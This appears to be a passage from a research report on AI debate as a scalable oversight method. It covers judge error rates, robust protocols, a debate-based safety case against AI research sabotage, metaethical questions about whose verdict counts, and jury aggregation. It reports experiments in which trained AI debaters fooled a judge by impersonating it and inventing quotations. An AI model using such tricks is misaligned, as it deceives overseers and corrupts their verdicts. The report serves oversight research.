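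A dishonest debater can exploit human errors more easily when disputing an argument than when making one. Suppose Alice gives an honest argument with 5,000 steps, all of which must be right, and people misjudge 0.1% of such steps. On average, they would wrongly reject five steps, and the chance that they would accept all 5,000 is less than 1%. Bob only has to find and dispute one step they would wrongly reject. If Alice is the dishonest one, she has to build her argument so that people would wrongly accept every false step Bob might dispute.

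### How large ε should be

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, objected in the comments on Irving's post that an experiment can't measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Irving replies that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. A team of experts with plenty of time could recheck a sample of ordinary judgements, which would give some idea of ε if we also knew the distribution. Showing with 95% confidence that people misjudge fewer than 0.1% of questions would require about 3,000 random questions without a single mistake. If the experts share a mistake with the judges, the recheck will miss it and the estimate of ε will be too low.

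Irving's other suggestion is to raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task developers care about, and then lower it a little. He says this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which debate is still useful, but people may make more mistakes than that ε allows.

Dai's other objection is that Alice may be unable to win anything. He imagines replacing the human judge with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no general method can determine for every program. Alice claims that a certain program stops. If the distribution covers all programs equally, only a tiny fraction of the questions bear on Alice's program, and Bob can overrule all of them. Alice then wins only if she could have proved her claim without the oracle. Dai isn't sure how relevant the analogy is, but the million questions above lead to the same problem. Dai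 assumes that Bob picks his set after hearing the topic, as in the version with Cliff.

Irving's reply deals only with how to set ε. A narrower distribution would help Alice. With the 1,000 questions about caffeine research, Bob could overrule only ten answers, and Alice could win with 60 studies out of 99. However, the narrower the topic, the less we know about how often people misjudge it. Making Bob choose his set before he hears the topic would also stop him from targeting one claim, but he would then have to anticipate the judge's mistakes on every subject.

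Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks the theory needs a much more detailed account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction, so a single number can't describe human error adequately. A more detailed account would also make Irving's rule less restrictive, because Bob's allowance would no longer have to cover the kinds of mistakes that designers had learned to predict.

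### Arguments that don't depend on a few answers

Irving's rule rewards arguments that would survive some wrong answers, and two other protocols are designed around the same property. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers it receives are wrong. This fraction covers only the questions the computation asks, so people's accuracy on other questions doesn't matter. If 66 of 99 studies support a claim, 16 answers (about 16%) can change without overturning the majority, but if only 50 support it, one change can overturn it.

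Robustness lets people check one AI system without a second debater. The system commits to a complete list of questions and answers and proves that the list leads to its conclusion. People then answer a random sample of only about 1/ε questions. If more than 10% of the list were false, 30 random checks would find a false answer about 96% of the time. Nobody can steer these checks, because the questions come from a computation fixed in advance and the system can't change its list once it knows the sample. No such shortcut exists in general for a computation whose output depends on every answer.

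Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural to require, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on a handful of their answers doesn't mean much. But the share of wrong answers a computation can tolerate has to cover both people's mistakes and the system's false answers. If a computation can tolerate 16% wrong answers and people misjudge 10% of its questions, the system's list can differ from people's answers on only 6%. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. This should help with random slips and mistakes caused by wording, but not with a mistake that most people share.

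*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* keeps the second debater. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims. Otherwise, he picks a smaller claim at random, and the debate continues on that claim. The table shows Bob's chance of picking a false one if Alice's conclusion about 99 papers is false.

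| What Alice says | Bob's chance of picking a false claim |
|---|---|
| 66 papers support her, and she needs a majority | At least 1/4 |
| 50 papers support her, and she needs a majority | At least 1/50 |
| All 99 support her, and she needs all of them | At least 1/99 |

The sensitivity, ρ, is roughly the reciprocal of these fractions, so it is about 4 in the first row. If Alice's argument has d levels, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, this is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ small claims, which is nearly a million. The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better for a given argument if its only access to human judgement is through questions.

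This protocol makes Alice avoid fragile arguments, but it still takes every human answer as correct. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the small claims that Bob's picks lead to. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of 190 repetitions about 85% of the time. The protocol could allow her a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only 1.6% of repetitions, and it would take thousands of repetitions to tell the two apart reliably. Low sensitivity therefore leaves some room for human error, but the protocol would need further rules to make use of it.

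### Guarantees that count the judge's slips

In these models of debate, human answers define what is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead assumes that a claim is true or false regardless of what people think, and that a person checking it can make mistakes. The person questions a single AI system in a series of small checks, rejecting the claim as soon as one check fails and accepting it after enough have passed.

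The guarantee depends on how often a false claim could pass each check and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a false claim passes any check at most 30% of the time, including passes caused by the person's mistakes, and a true claim fails a check 1% of the time.

| Checks | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 30% | 99% |
| 5 | up to 0.24% | 95% |
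| 10 | up to 0.0006% | 90% |

More checks protect better against false claims, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Tired reviewers also make more mistakes, so a long review can be worse than a short one.

The checks don't have to be independent, but the rates must hold whatever the AI system has said so far. This assumption rules out the problem of the 20 questions. If the system could steer the person to a question they always misjudge, a false claim would pass that check every time, and the 30% would be wrong. The paper's main safeguard is to choose the questions at random. For example, to check a conference schedule for conflicts, the organiser randomly picks one requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once.

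Random choice works well only when a false claim breaks many requirements. If a schedule breaks 20 of its 200 requirements, about 29 random checks will find a conflict with 95% probability. If it breaks only one, reaching that probability would take about 600 checks, so the organiser might as well check all 200 requirements. Someone still has to measure how often people make mistakes, because the paper's simulations use AI models in place of people.

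### Human error in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
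2. A system that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low while it is in use.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Human judgement matters most for the second claim. Here M is the whole tree of possible arguments and replies, with people judging the end of every branch, and the hope is that a single debate gives nearly the same answer. For that answer to be true, people must judge the ends of the branches well. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they require a limit only on systematic error. Because a model that imitates people judges most of the debates, they limit both how far people's judgements can be from the truth and how far the model's can be from people's.

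Trial debates could provide evidence about the people, whose judgements researchers could compare with known answers in mathematics and check for familiar biases elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is unclear how much systematic error is acceptable. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. To make it easier, they leave out questions that involve value judgements. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. This resembles Irving's rule, except that the question goes unanswered instead of going to Bob.

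Some errors don't come from any single human answer. Alice could use a word in different senses in two parts of her argument. Each part might be true, and a judge who sees only one would have no reason to object. Bowkis and colleagues describe a related problem, in which every piece of evidence is sound but several rely on the same assumption, so together they look stronger than they are. Overruling the judge on a fraction of questions wouldn't help in either case, because the judge's answers are all correct.

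The fourth claim depends on how errors are spread. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each research project, an average of one is bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten in one project is about one in ten million. But if they cluster, one project in ten could contain ten bad actions and the rest none, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues reset the system between projects to make coordination harder, and they assume that any error could be as harmful as possible. They would also debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every debate. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass three only once in a thousand times. Three debates would be no better than one, however, if the paper passed because of a mistake that the judge makes every time.

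### Whether training finds the judge's mistakes

Debaters can exploit a judge's mistakes without deliberately looking for them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 90 errors that reviewers would notice and 10 that they wouldn't. If training removes 80 of the first kind and none of the second, the total falls from 100 to 20, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 50%. An error rate measured before training would therefore be a poor guide to the judge's reliability afterwards.

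Kenton and colleagues observed this kind of pressure in their experiment with mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. The solver trained without a critic got the judge to accept wrong solutions, partly by adding comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions before training was a third complete. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop the same habits.

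Training put the same pressure on the critic. Early on, it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic started to invent quotations from the solver's work, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. So training pushed both players to exploit the judge's mistakes, and debate helped to the extent that each could restrain the other.

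In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train a critic to persuade the judge of whichever side was right. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it acted as the judge. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its rulings were too noisy to learn from. If it was hard to persuade, some of its mistakes may have been errors that survive the best arguments, but a better critic might still have corrected them.

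The researchers could see all this because they knew the answers to the problems. On a question of law or research strategy, they would have seen the solver's reward rise without knowing whether its answers were improving or the judge was getting easier to fool.

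## Whose judgment defines the correct answer when judges disagree

When a debate is about a mathematics problem, we can check the judge's verdict against an answer key to see whether the debate misled the judge. Many questions people bring to AI systems have no answer key, so one judge's verdict can only be compared with another's. If two judges have heard the best arguments and still disagree, it isn't obvious that either has made a mistake.

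### A disagreement about lead and a disagreement about money

Maya and Tom, the judges from the town with the lead pipes, first disagree about whether the tap water contains more than 10 micrograms of lead per litre. This is a question of fact, so one of them must be wrong. But both may have reasoned well, because careful judges with different priors can reach opposite answers from the same evidence.

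A laboratory then measures the lead and settles the matter. The town has a million dollars, enough either to replace the pipes or to keep its clinic open at night. Maya and Tom agree on how many children the lead would harm and how many patients the clinic would save, but no measurement will settle which the town should choose. Maya still wants new pipes because she thinks a town owes most to its children, and Tom wants the clinic because it would save more lives.

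A moral realist, who thinks that some things matter more than others whatever anyone believes, would say that one of them is wrong here too. The philosopher David Enoch tentatively concludes in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that disagreement is much less of a problem for this view than people tend to think. People disagreed about lead before they could measure it, and there was still a correct answer. Even if the realist is right, nobody has an instrument for checking a verdict about pipes and clinics.

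One could say instead that Maya and Tom are only reporting preferences. Then both speak truly, but they don't contradict each other, so it's hard to explain why they keep arguing. In 2004, Max Kölbel defined a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither is mistaken. He allows for this by making the truth of some claims depend on a perspective, so "the pipes matter more" can be true from Maya's perspective and false from Tom's. One objection is that if Tom accepts that Maya isn't mistaken, he seems to have no reason to change her mind.

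Faultless disagreement is a practical problem for debate because one side has to win. If Alice argues for the pipes, she wins when Maya judges and loses when Tom does. Training on such verdicts would teach debaters to guess who is judging.

### Magistrates who follow different rules

The two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart, as the decisions of court judges show. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a promise to return to court or required a financial guarantee first.

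Most of the magistrates were fairly predictable. For 17 of the 21, a short series of yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. But the questions differed from one magistrate to the next. Models of two magistrates predicted opposite rulings in 94% of the cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. In matched pairs of similar cases, the rulings were the same 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both cases, and about 55% of the time when two different magistrates did.

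Which magistrate heard a case clearly mattered, but the difference between 76% and 55% is probably somewhat exaggerated. No two magistrates ruled on the same case, and the records leave out details such as how violent an assault was. Manchanda and colleagues had also removed the roughly 18% of decisions that none of their good models of the magistrate could predict. They read 100 of these and traced them all to errors or gaps in the records, but removing them still makes each magistrate look more consistent. They describe 55% as close to random guessing, which would be true only if magistrates granted release without payment in about half of cases. In the full dataset, magistrates refused it in 82.5% of cases, so two decisions picked at random would have matched about 71% of the time.

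We can't tell from these figures whether any magistrate was wrong. Two magistrates might agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or committing another offence, but one might release people below 30% and the other only those below 10%. Or they might share a limit of 15% but estimate the chance differently. Data on what defendants did after release would help to test the estimates, but it wouldn't show whether 10% or 30% is the right limit. The law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of a risk before a magistrate demands money, and leaves much of the rest to the magistrate.

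Some differences would be mistakes under almost any standard. Race was among the 15 most useful predictors for 12 of the 21 magistrates. It may have stood in for something missing from the records, but a magistrate who treated race itself as a reason would be at fault, however consistently they did so.

### Detecting the answer or making it correct

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can likewise ask whether a judge recognizes the correct answer or makes an answer correct by choosing it. A doctor who reads an X-ray can be wrong about a fracture, because the bone was broken or intact before the doctor looked. Parents who name their child can't be wrong in the same way, because a name becomes the child's when they choose it.

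If the correct answer is defined as whatever the actual judge decides after the best possible debate, no error can survive the best arguments, and the report's main question becomes trivial. Mathematical models of debate rely on a similar assumption when they treat human answers to small questions as given.

On an intermediate view, the correct answer is whatever a better judge would say, and the actual judge tries to detect it. The actual judge can then be mistaken even about values, without anyone having to find moral facts that are independent of all judges. This view still requires someone to specify who the better judge is.

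### Correcting the judge

If the judge's actual opinion defines the correct answer, we can find that answer by asking them, which is a great advantage. For a matter of taste, such as which of two holidays sounds more fun, that may be enough. But this standard also counts a verdict as correct when it results from the judge's weaknesses. If Maya would have favoured the clinic had Bob spoken last, both that verdict and the one she actually gave would be correct.

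A natural improvement is to ask what the judge would say with better information and clearer reasoning. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. This correction relies only on Fred's own aim, so he has little reason to object that someone else's was imposed on him.

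The further the correction goes, the weaker this argument becomes. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and their corrected self "distance". It is short if the person would readily agree after an explanation, medium if agreement would take long education and argument, and long if the person would find the corrected view incomprehensible. He adds that the correction may fail to give an answer because the person could develop in several directions ("spread") or because their wishes conflict ("muddle"). Fred's wishes are muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B but would still be indignant to find box A empty. A judge with a dogmatic belief may be similarly muddled, and then there is no simple answer to what the judge "really" thinks.

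Yudkowsky thinks that, between people, a friend's judgment should stand if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. By that rule, the verdict of a judge who has heard the best arguments would normally stand. He thinks a very powerful AI system needs different precautions, since granting a dangerous wish could be a disaster even after a warning.

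Irving also favours limited correction. In *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that one should go "a little ways" towards what people would think after unlimited reflection and then stop, because going too far is risky and likely to produce strange errors. This seems sensible, but it makes the correct answer depend on where one stops. If Tom would switch to the pipes after a week of thought and back to the clinic after a year, somebody has to decide which of those answers counts as correct.

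### One ideal judge for everyone

Correcting Maya and Tom separately may leave them disagreeing. Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, published in 1952, uses a single standard for both. An act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them, has no personal stake or passions that favour one side, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. As Jason Kawall explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), the observer's approval makes the act right, rather than being a response to a rightness that was already there.

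On Firth's theory, Maya and Tom are making conflicting claims about the same observer's reaction, so they can't both be right. The 2022 article *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* defends the theory on the ground that it allows for real disagreement of this kind.

A common objection is that people can't know what an all-knowing observer would approve of. Kawall replies that we only need to predict the observer's reaction, much as we can predict a bat's behaviour without being able to navigate by echo. We can also look at well-informed people of good character. His example is Dorothy Day, who spent decades helping the poor in New York and, as far as anyone knows, decided what was right without considering irrelevant facts such as the motion of distant comets. This reply works well for easy cases such as torture, but it helps less when well-informed people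 of good character disagree, and those are the cases we wanted an ideal judge for.

Firth's theory faces a deeper difficulty if two ideal observers could react differently. One might side with Maya and the other with Tom, and the theory would then count neither choice as right. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) addresses this by holding that a person has a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would come to share the relevant desire. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, know everything relevant, reason correctly, and have desires that fit together. Smith was optimistic that their desires would converge. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* reports that his evidence was the tendency of past moral arguments to end in agreement. Slavery is one example, but wars, laws and economic change also helped to end it, so the agreement doesn't show how much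 the arguments achieved by themselves.

*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) examines what convergence would require. Fully rational people would presumably still differ over chocolate and vanilla, but Smith can allow for this by treating a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. Smith prefers beer to wine, but agrees that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar would be worth visiting. People with different tastes can therefore agree that everyone should drink what they like.

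This doesn't work for ideals, which Sobel, following Allan Gibbard, distinguishes from tastes. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be happy to eat it if he came to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy it. For full convergence, rational people would have to share the same ideals and agree on which preferences are ideals and which are tastes. Some people treat dressing well as a taste, while others think they ought to do it even when they don't feel like it. Sobel sees no good reason to expect perfect information to remove every such difference. He also denies that it has to, since his liking for chocolate gives him a reason to choose it even though another rational person might not like it.

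Smith has since given up part of the argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says the route he took in 1994 "leads to a dead end." He still thinks morality is objective, but now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. If that works, it may rule out some verdicts for every judge, though it is less clear that it would settle the choice between pipes and a clinic.

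### Corrected verdicts that never meet

Sharon Street accepts that judges may never agree, even after their mistakes are corrected. According to her constructivism, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values, once those values are consistent with each other and with the facts. Maya can still be mistaken, for instance if she hasn't noticed that her principle about children would also require closing the old people's home she wants to save. But if Maya and Tom each correct all such mistakes and still disagree, neither is wrong.

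The standard objection is the ideally coherent Caligula, an imagined emperor who wants above all to make others suffer and whose values are perfectly consistent. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people. Others would have every reason to stop him, but they couldn't truthfully tell him he had made a mistake. Some constructivists find this intolerable and argue, following Kant, that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to respecting other people.

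Consistency may also fail to give each person a single answer. If Tom believes both that the town must save as many lives as possible and that it must put children first, he can become consistent by giving up either belief. He would then favour the clinic or the pipes, depending on which belief he gave up. Unless he holds one belief more firmly, his own values don't determine which to drop.

In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) treats the lack of convergence in people's responses as a recurring problem for any theory on which something is valuable because of how we respond to it. If we don't all respond alike, the theory's defenders have to specify a narrower group or give up the idea of one answer for everyone. A debate designer has the same choice and makes it by picking a judge, knowingly or not.

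### Values corrected by reflection

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), the best-known discussion of people's role in debate, only partly settles whose judgment defines the correct answer. It defines human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with differences between groups taken into account. The standard is therefore a corrected human judge. Irving and Askell deliberately set aside whether something could be good even if most people would reject it, because nobody knows how to train an AI system on that kind of goodness.

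The word "suitably" leaves open when to stop correcting. Irving and Askell imagine a person with no biases, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time, but say it is unclear whether this ideal is well defined for real people. Removing a person's faults may not leave a perfect reasoner, because the faults aren't separate from the way the person reasons.

"Taken into account" is just as open, because a town could take a difference of opinion into account in at least three ways. Suppose 60% of the town would favour the pipes after reflection and 40% the clinic. The town could follow the majority and replace the pipes. It could divide the money in proportion, which might replace just over half the pipes and leave lead in the rest. Or it could look for something both groups can accept, such as filters for homes with children and a clinic that opens on weekend nights.

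For some questions, the relevant group determines which answer is correct. Irving and Askell mention a game in which one player invests money with another, who decides how much to return. The accepted rule may be to return at least half in one community and something else in another. Asking earlier players what people should return would reveal the rule, so an outside judge can find the right answer for that community without sharing its values.

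Irving and Askell expect other disagreements to persist even after ideal reflection. They suggest that an AI system that recognises such a disagreement should choose something reasonable on either view, ask people to deliberate further, or do nothing. They admit that a driver whose brakes have failed can't wait, but think that inaction is usually safe when the alternative might be a catastrophe. Doing nothing is a less attractive default in the town, where it leaves the lead in place and the clinic closed.

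### Acting only where wishes agree

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a future AI system far more capable than people should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The system would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly conflict with them.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He also thinks blocking an action should take less agreement than starting one. For example, if our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, that would justify stopping anyone from destroying all of it, but not filling people's lives with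 it. Where people's wishes diverge, the system should leave their options open, and if the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should fail visibly and safely.

A debate could use a modest version of this rule by reporting an answer only if judges with different values accept it, and otherwise reporting what they disagree about. If Maya and Tom agree that the town shouldn't spend the million dollars on a statue, the rule would exclude the statue and leave the town to choose between the pipes and the clinic.

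Somebody must still decide whose wishes count under the rule and how to compare a strong wish with a weak one. The rule also favours the status quo, which suits people who are content with it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* records that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. The cautious part, refusing to choose for people where their considered wishes conflict, is useful even without the imagined AI system.

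### A patient deciding how much risk to take

Elena has a weak spot in an artery that could burst and kill her. An operation would remove the danger, but 3% of patients die during it. Without it, she has about a 1% chance each year of dying from a burst. (The figures are invented.) She asks an AI system whether to have the operation, and two debaters argue the case.

| Chance of dying from the artery or the operation | Operate now | Wait |
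|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 3% | 1% |
| Within ten years | 3% | about 10% |

The operation is the better choice if Elena wants the best chance of being alive in ten years. Waiting is better if she cares most about being at her daughter's wedding next spring. The right answer therefore depends on how much immediate risk she should accept to avoid a larger one later, and the candidates for the role of judge settle this differently:

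| Whose judgement counts | What happens in Elena's case |
|---|---|
| The actual judge | A rater who fears surgery tells her to wait |
| The judge's corrected self | The rater learns the true figures but may still apply their own fear |
| One ideal judge | Might choose for her, or might say that the choice is hers |
| Elena | Her own priorities decide, even if she has misunderstood the figures |
| Surgeons | They know the figures best, but may weigh the risks as surgeons |
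| The public | Other people's priorities decide what happens to her body |

Elena has the strongest claim, because her life is at stake and she knows what she cares about. The main objection is that she may be frightened or misinformed, or that her choice may depend on whether her doctor says that 97% survive or that 3% die. These are reasons to correct her understanding before she decides, not to replace her priorities with somebody else's. Smith's treatment of tastes supports the same conclusion, since even an ideal judge could regard her attitude to risk as part of her circumstances. But somebody who believes that a parent has a duty to live as long as possible holds an ideal about risk, and won't accept that how much risk to take is simply up to her.

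Surgeons are best qualified to judge the 3% figure. Many judges couldn't assess a study of survival after surgery, and a single question may require more kinds of expertise than any one person has. But even on factual questions, experts fall for some of the same reasoning errors as other people, if perhaps less often, and Irving and Askell note that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Surgeons also have no special authority over how much a wedding matters. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited expertise and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI. Hiring more experts would help mainly with the first.

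The public has little claim on Elena's decision, but it has a stronger claim when other people bear the consequences. If the hospital can do only 50 such operations a year and 80 people need one, somebody has to set a rule for all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes an influential view called public reason, which holds that a government may use force only if it can justify doing so by principles that all citizens could reasonably accept. This protects people from having a neighbour's ideals imposed on them. But perhaps no principle for choosing the 50 patients meets that standard, which would leave no principle to act on.

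### Separating the facts from the priorities

The candidates compete less if each answers a different part of the question. The debaters first argue about the chances of dying, before a judge with medical knowledge. Elena then says how she weighs an early death against a later one, and a second judge checks that the recommendation follows from those chances and her preference. The result could also be conditional, recommending surgery for a patient who wants the best chance of living ten years and waiting for one who cares more about next spring. Maya and Tom could both accept that answer, whichever option they would choose for themselves.

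Sometimes the first part is enough. If a debate establishes that the local surgeon's patients die in 12% of operations rather than 3%, Elena no longer has to choose between safety over one year and safety over ten, because waiting is safer over both.

On Clearer Thinking, Irving suggested something similar for cultural differences. Someone from a culture that accepts eating dogs could write down that norm, and a rater who dislikes it could then check whether an answer respects it. In the same way, a judge who would never risk surgery can check whether an answer follows from Elena's stated priorities instead of applying their own. Irving would also combine what the user wants with what the company and society want, so that a system doesn't help someone plan an attack, but he doesn't say how much weight each should get.

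Irving and Askell say that facts and values are too entangled to separate neatly when building models of what people want, and Elena's case shows how they mix. The table of risks counts only deaths. If the operation also causes a stroke in 4% of patients, someone has to decide whether a mild stroke belongs in the table, and that is partly a decision about what matters. Anyone who calls an operation "safe" or "successful" makes the same kind of decision without stating it. A surgeon, for example, may call it successful when the artery holds but the patient can no longer work.

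Values also affect how much evidence is enough. Suppose the only study of patients like Elena is small and puts the risk of dying during surgery between 1% and 8%. The medical judge has to decide whether to report 3%, report the whole range, or say that nobody knows. A judge who thinks a needless death in surgery is worse than a death from waiting will want stronger evidence before calling the operation safer. Reporting the whole range leaves that decision to Elena, as long as she can understand the range.

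Her priorities may depend on facts she can't yet know. She may imagine that living with the weak artery will be unbearable and find after a month that she hardly thinks about it, or the reverse. The debaters can tell her how other patients felt, but not how she will feel. She may also have had no settled view about risk until she had to answer the question. Two equally fair debates could then leave her with different views, and neither would have revealed a priority she already held.

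## Combining the verdicts of several judges

Each judge brings their own beliefs, biases and priorities to a debate, so an obvious precaution is to have several judges vote. How much this helps depends on why they disagree and whether those who agree tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a majority beats a single judge

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how reliable a majority is. His jury theorem assumes an odd number of judges who choose between two answers, one of them correct, and who each have the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If it is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single judge, and larger panels are even less accurate.

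Suppose three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. A majority of eleven such judges is right about 75% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of eleven about 25%.

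A shared bias can remove the gain from combining verdicts even if judges are right 60% of the time on average. Suppose half of the questions are straightforward, and each judge gets 80% of them right. On the other half, a common intuition points to the wrong answer, and each judge gets only 40% right.

| Judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | 80% on half the questions, 40% on the rest |
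|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 51% |

In the last column, 101 judges do worse than one. They get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

Judges of a debate are especially likely to share mistakes, because they all read the same transcript, including any misleading arguments in it. Giving each judge a separate debate on the same question would help if the honest debater had forgotten something in one of them. It would help less against a skilled dishonest debater, who would use the same misleading argument every time.

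*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that asking the same AI judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of different AI models judged 60 debates, and only 38.3% of its decisions were unanimous. This disagreement is a good sign if it means the models have different weaknesses, but models that guessed at random would disagree too.

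### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

When a debate turns on several claims, the panel's answer can depend on which of them it votes on. Suppose Alice argues that new pipes would make a town's water safe. She is right only if the lead comes from the old pipes and the water contains nothing else harmful. Three judges reach these opinions:

| Judge | The lead comes from the pipes | Nothing else is harmful | New pipes would make the water safe |
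|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's verdicts are inconsistent, even though each judge's own verdicts are consistent. Alice wins if the panel votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but Bob wins if it votes directly on the conclusion. This is called the discursive dilemma.

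The debate's protocol can decide the outcome without anyone noticing. Judges who vote after reading a whole debate are voting on its conclusion. Under a protocol that narrows the debate to one disputed claim, Bob would have to choose a premise to attack, and he would lose two to one on either. The same three judges, with the same opinions, would therefore give opposite verdicts under the two protocols.

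We can compare the two methods if we know how accurate the judges are. Suppose each of three judges is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. The table shows how often the panel reaches the right conclusion.

| The facts | Voting on premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | 61% | 49% |
| One is true | 83% | 89% |
| Neither is true | 95% | 98% |

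A panel is better at recognising a true conclusion, and slightly worse at rejecting a false one, when it votes on the premises rather than on the conclusion. The difference grows as judges are added. With eleven judges, the panel recognises a true conclusion 85% of the time if it votes on the premises and 47% of the time if it votes on the conclusion. A single judge accepts both true premises with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Because this is just under half, adding judges makes a majority vote on the conclusion less likely to recognise a true one.

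Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting rule avoids the dilemma altogether. When some claims follow from others, as they do here, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent opinions.
- It counts every judge equally.
- It treats every claim alike, so the same votes for two claims give the same result for both.
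- Its answers are always complete and consistent.

The example proves this for three judges. If the rule counts judges equally and treats claims alike, only the number of votes for a claim matters. Suppose two votes are enough for the panel to accept a claim. The panel then accepts both premises and must also accept the conclusion, which only Maya supports, so one vote must be enough too. But Ruth's claim that the lead doesn't come from the pipes also has one vote, so the panel contradicts itself. Now suppose two votes aren't enough. The panel then rejects the claim that the lead comes from the pipes and must accept Ruth's denial of it, so one vote is enough. The conclusion also has one vote, so the panel must accept it despite having rejected a premise it requires.

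A panel can still work well if it gives up one of the conditions. It can vote only on the premises, which treats premises and conclusions differently. It can let an expert chair decide, which gives one judge more power than the others. It can also decline to answer some questions. If the panel votes only on the conclusion, the problem doesn't arise, but it may be unable to give reasons that most of its members accept.

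### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel in their experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. To study voting, they reanalysed existing judgments by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three and counting the votes in each group. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met.

The majority was right in 31 of the 72 groups (43.1%) before the debate and in 45 (62.5%) afterwards. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, the majority was right in 33 groups (45.8%) before and 47 (65.3%) after. The increase after the debate was statistically significant with both methods.

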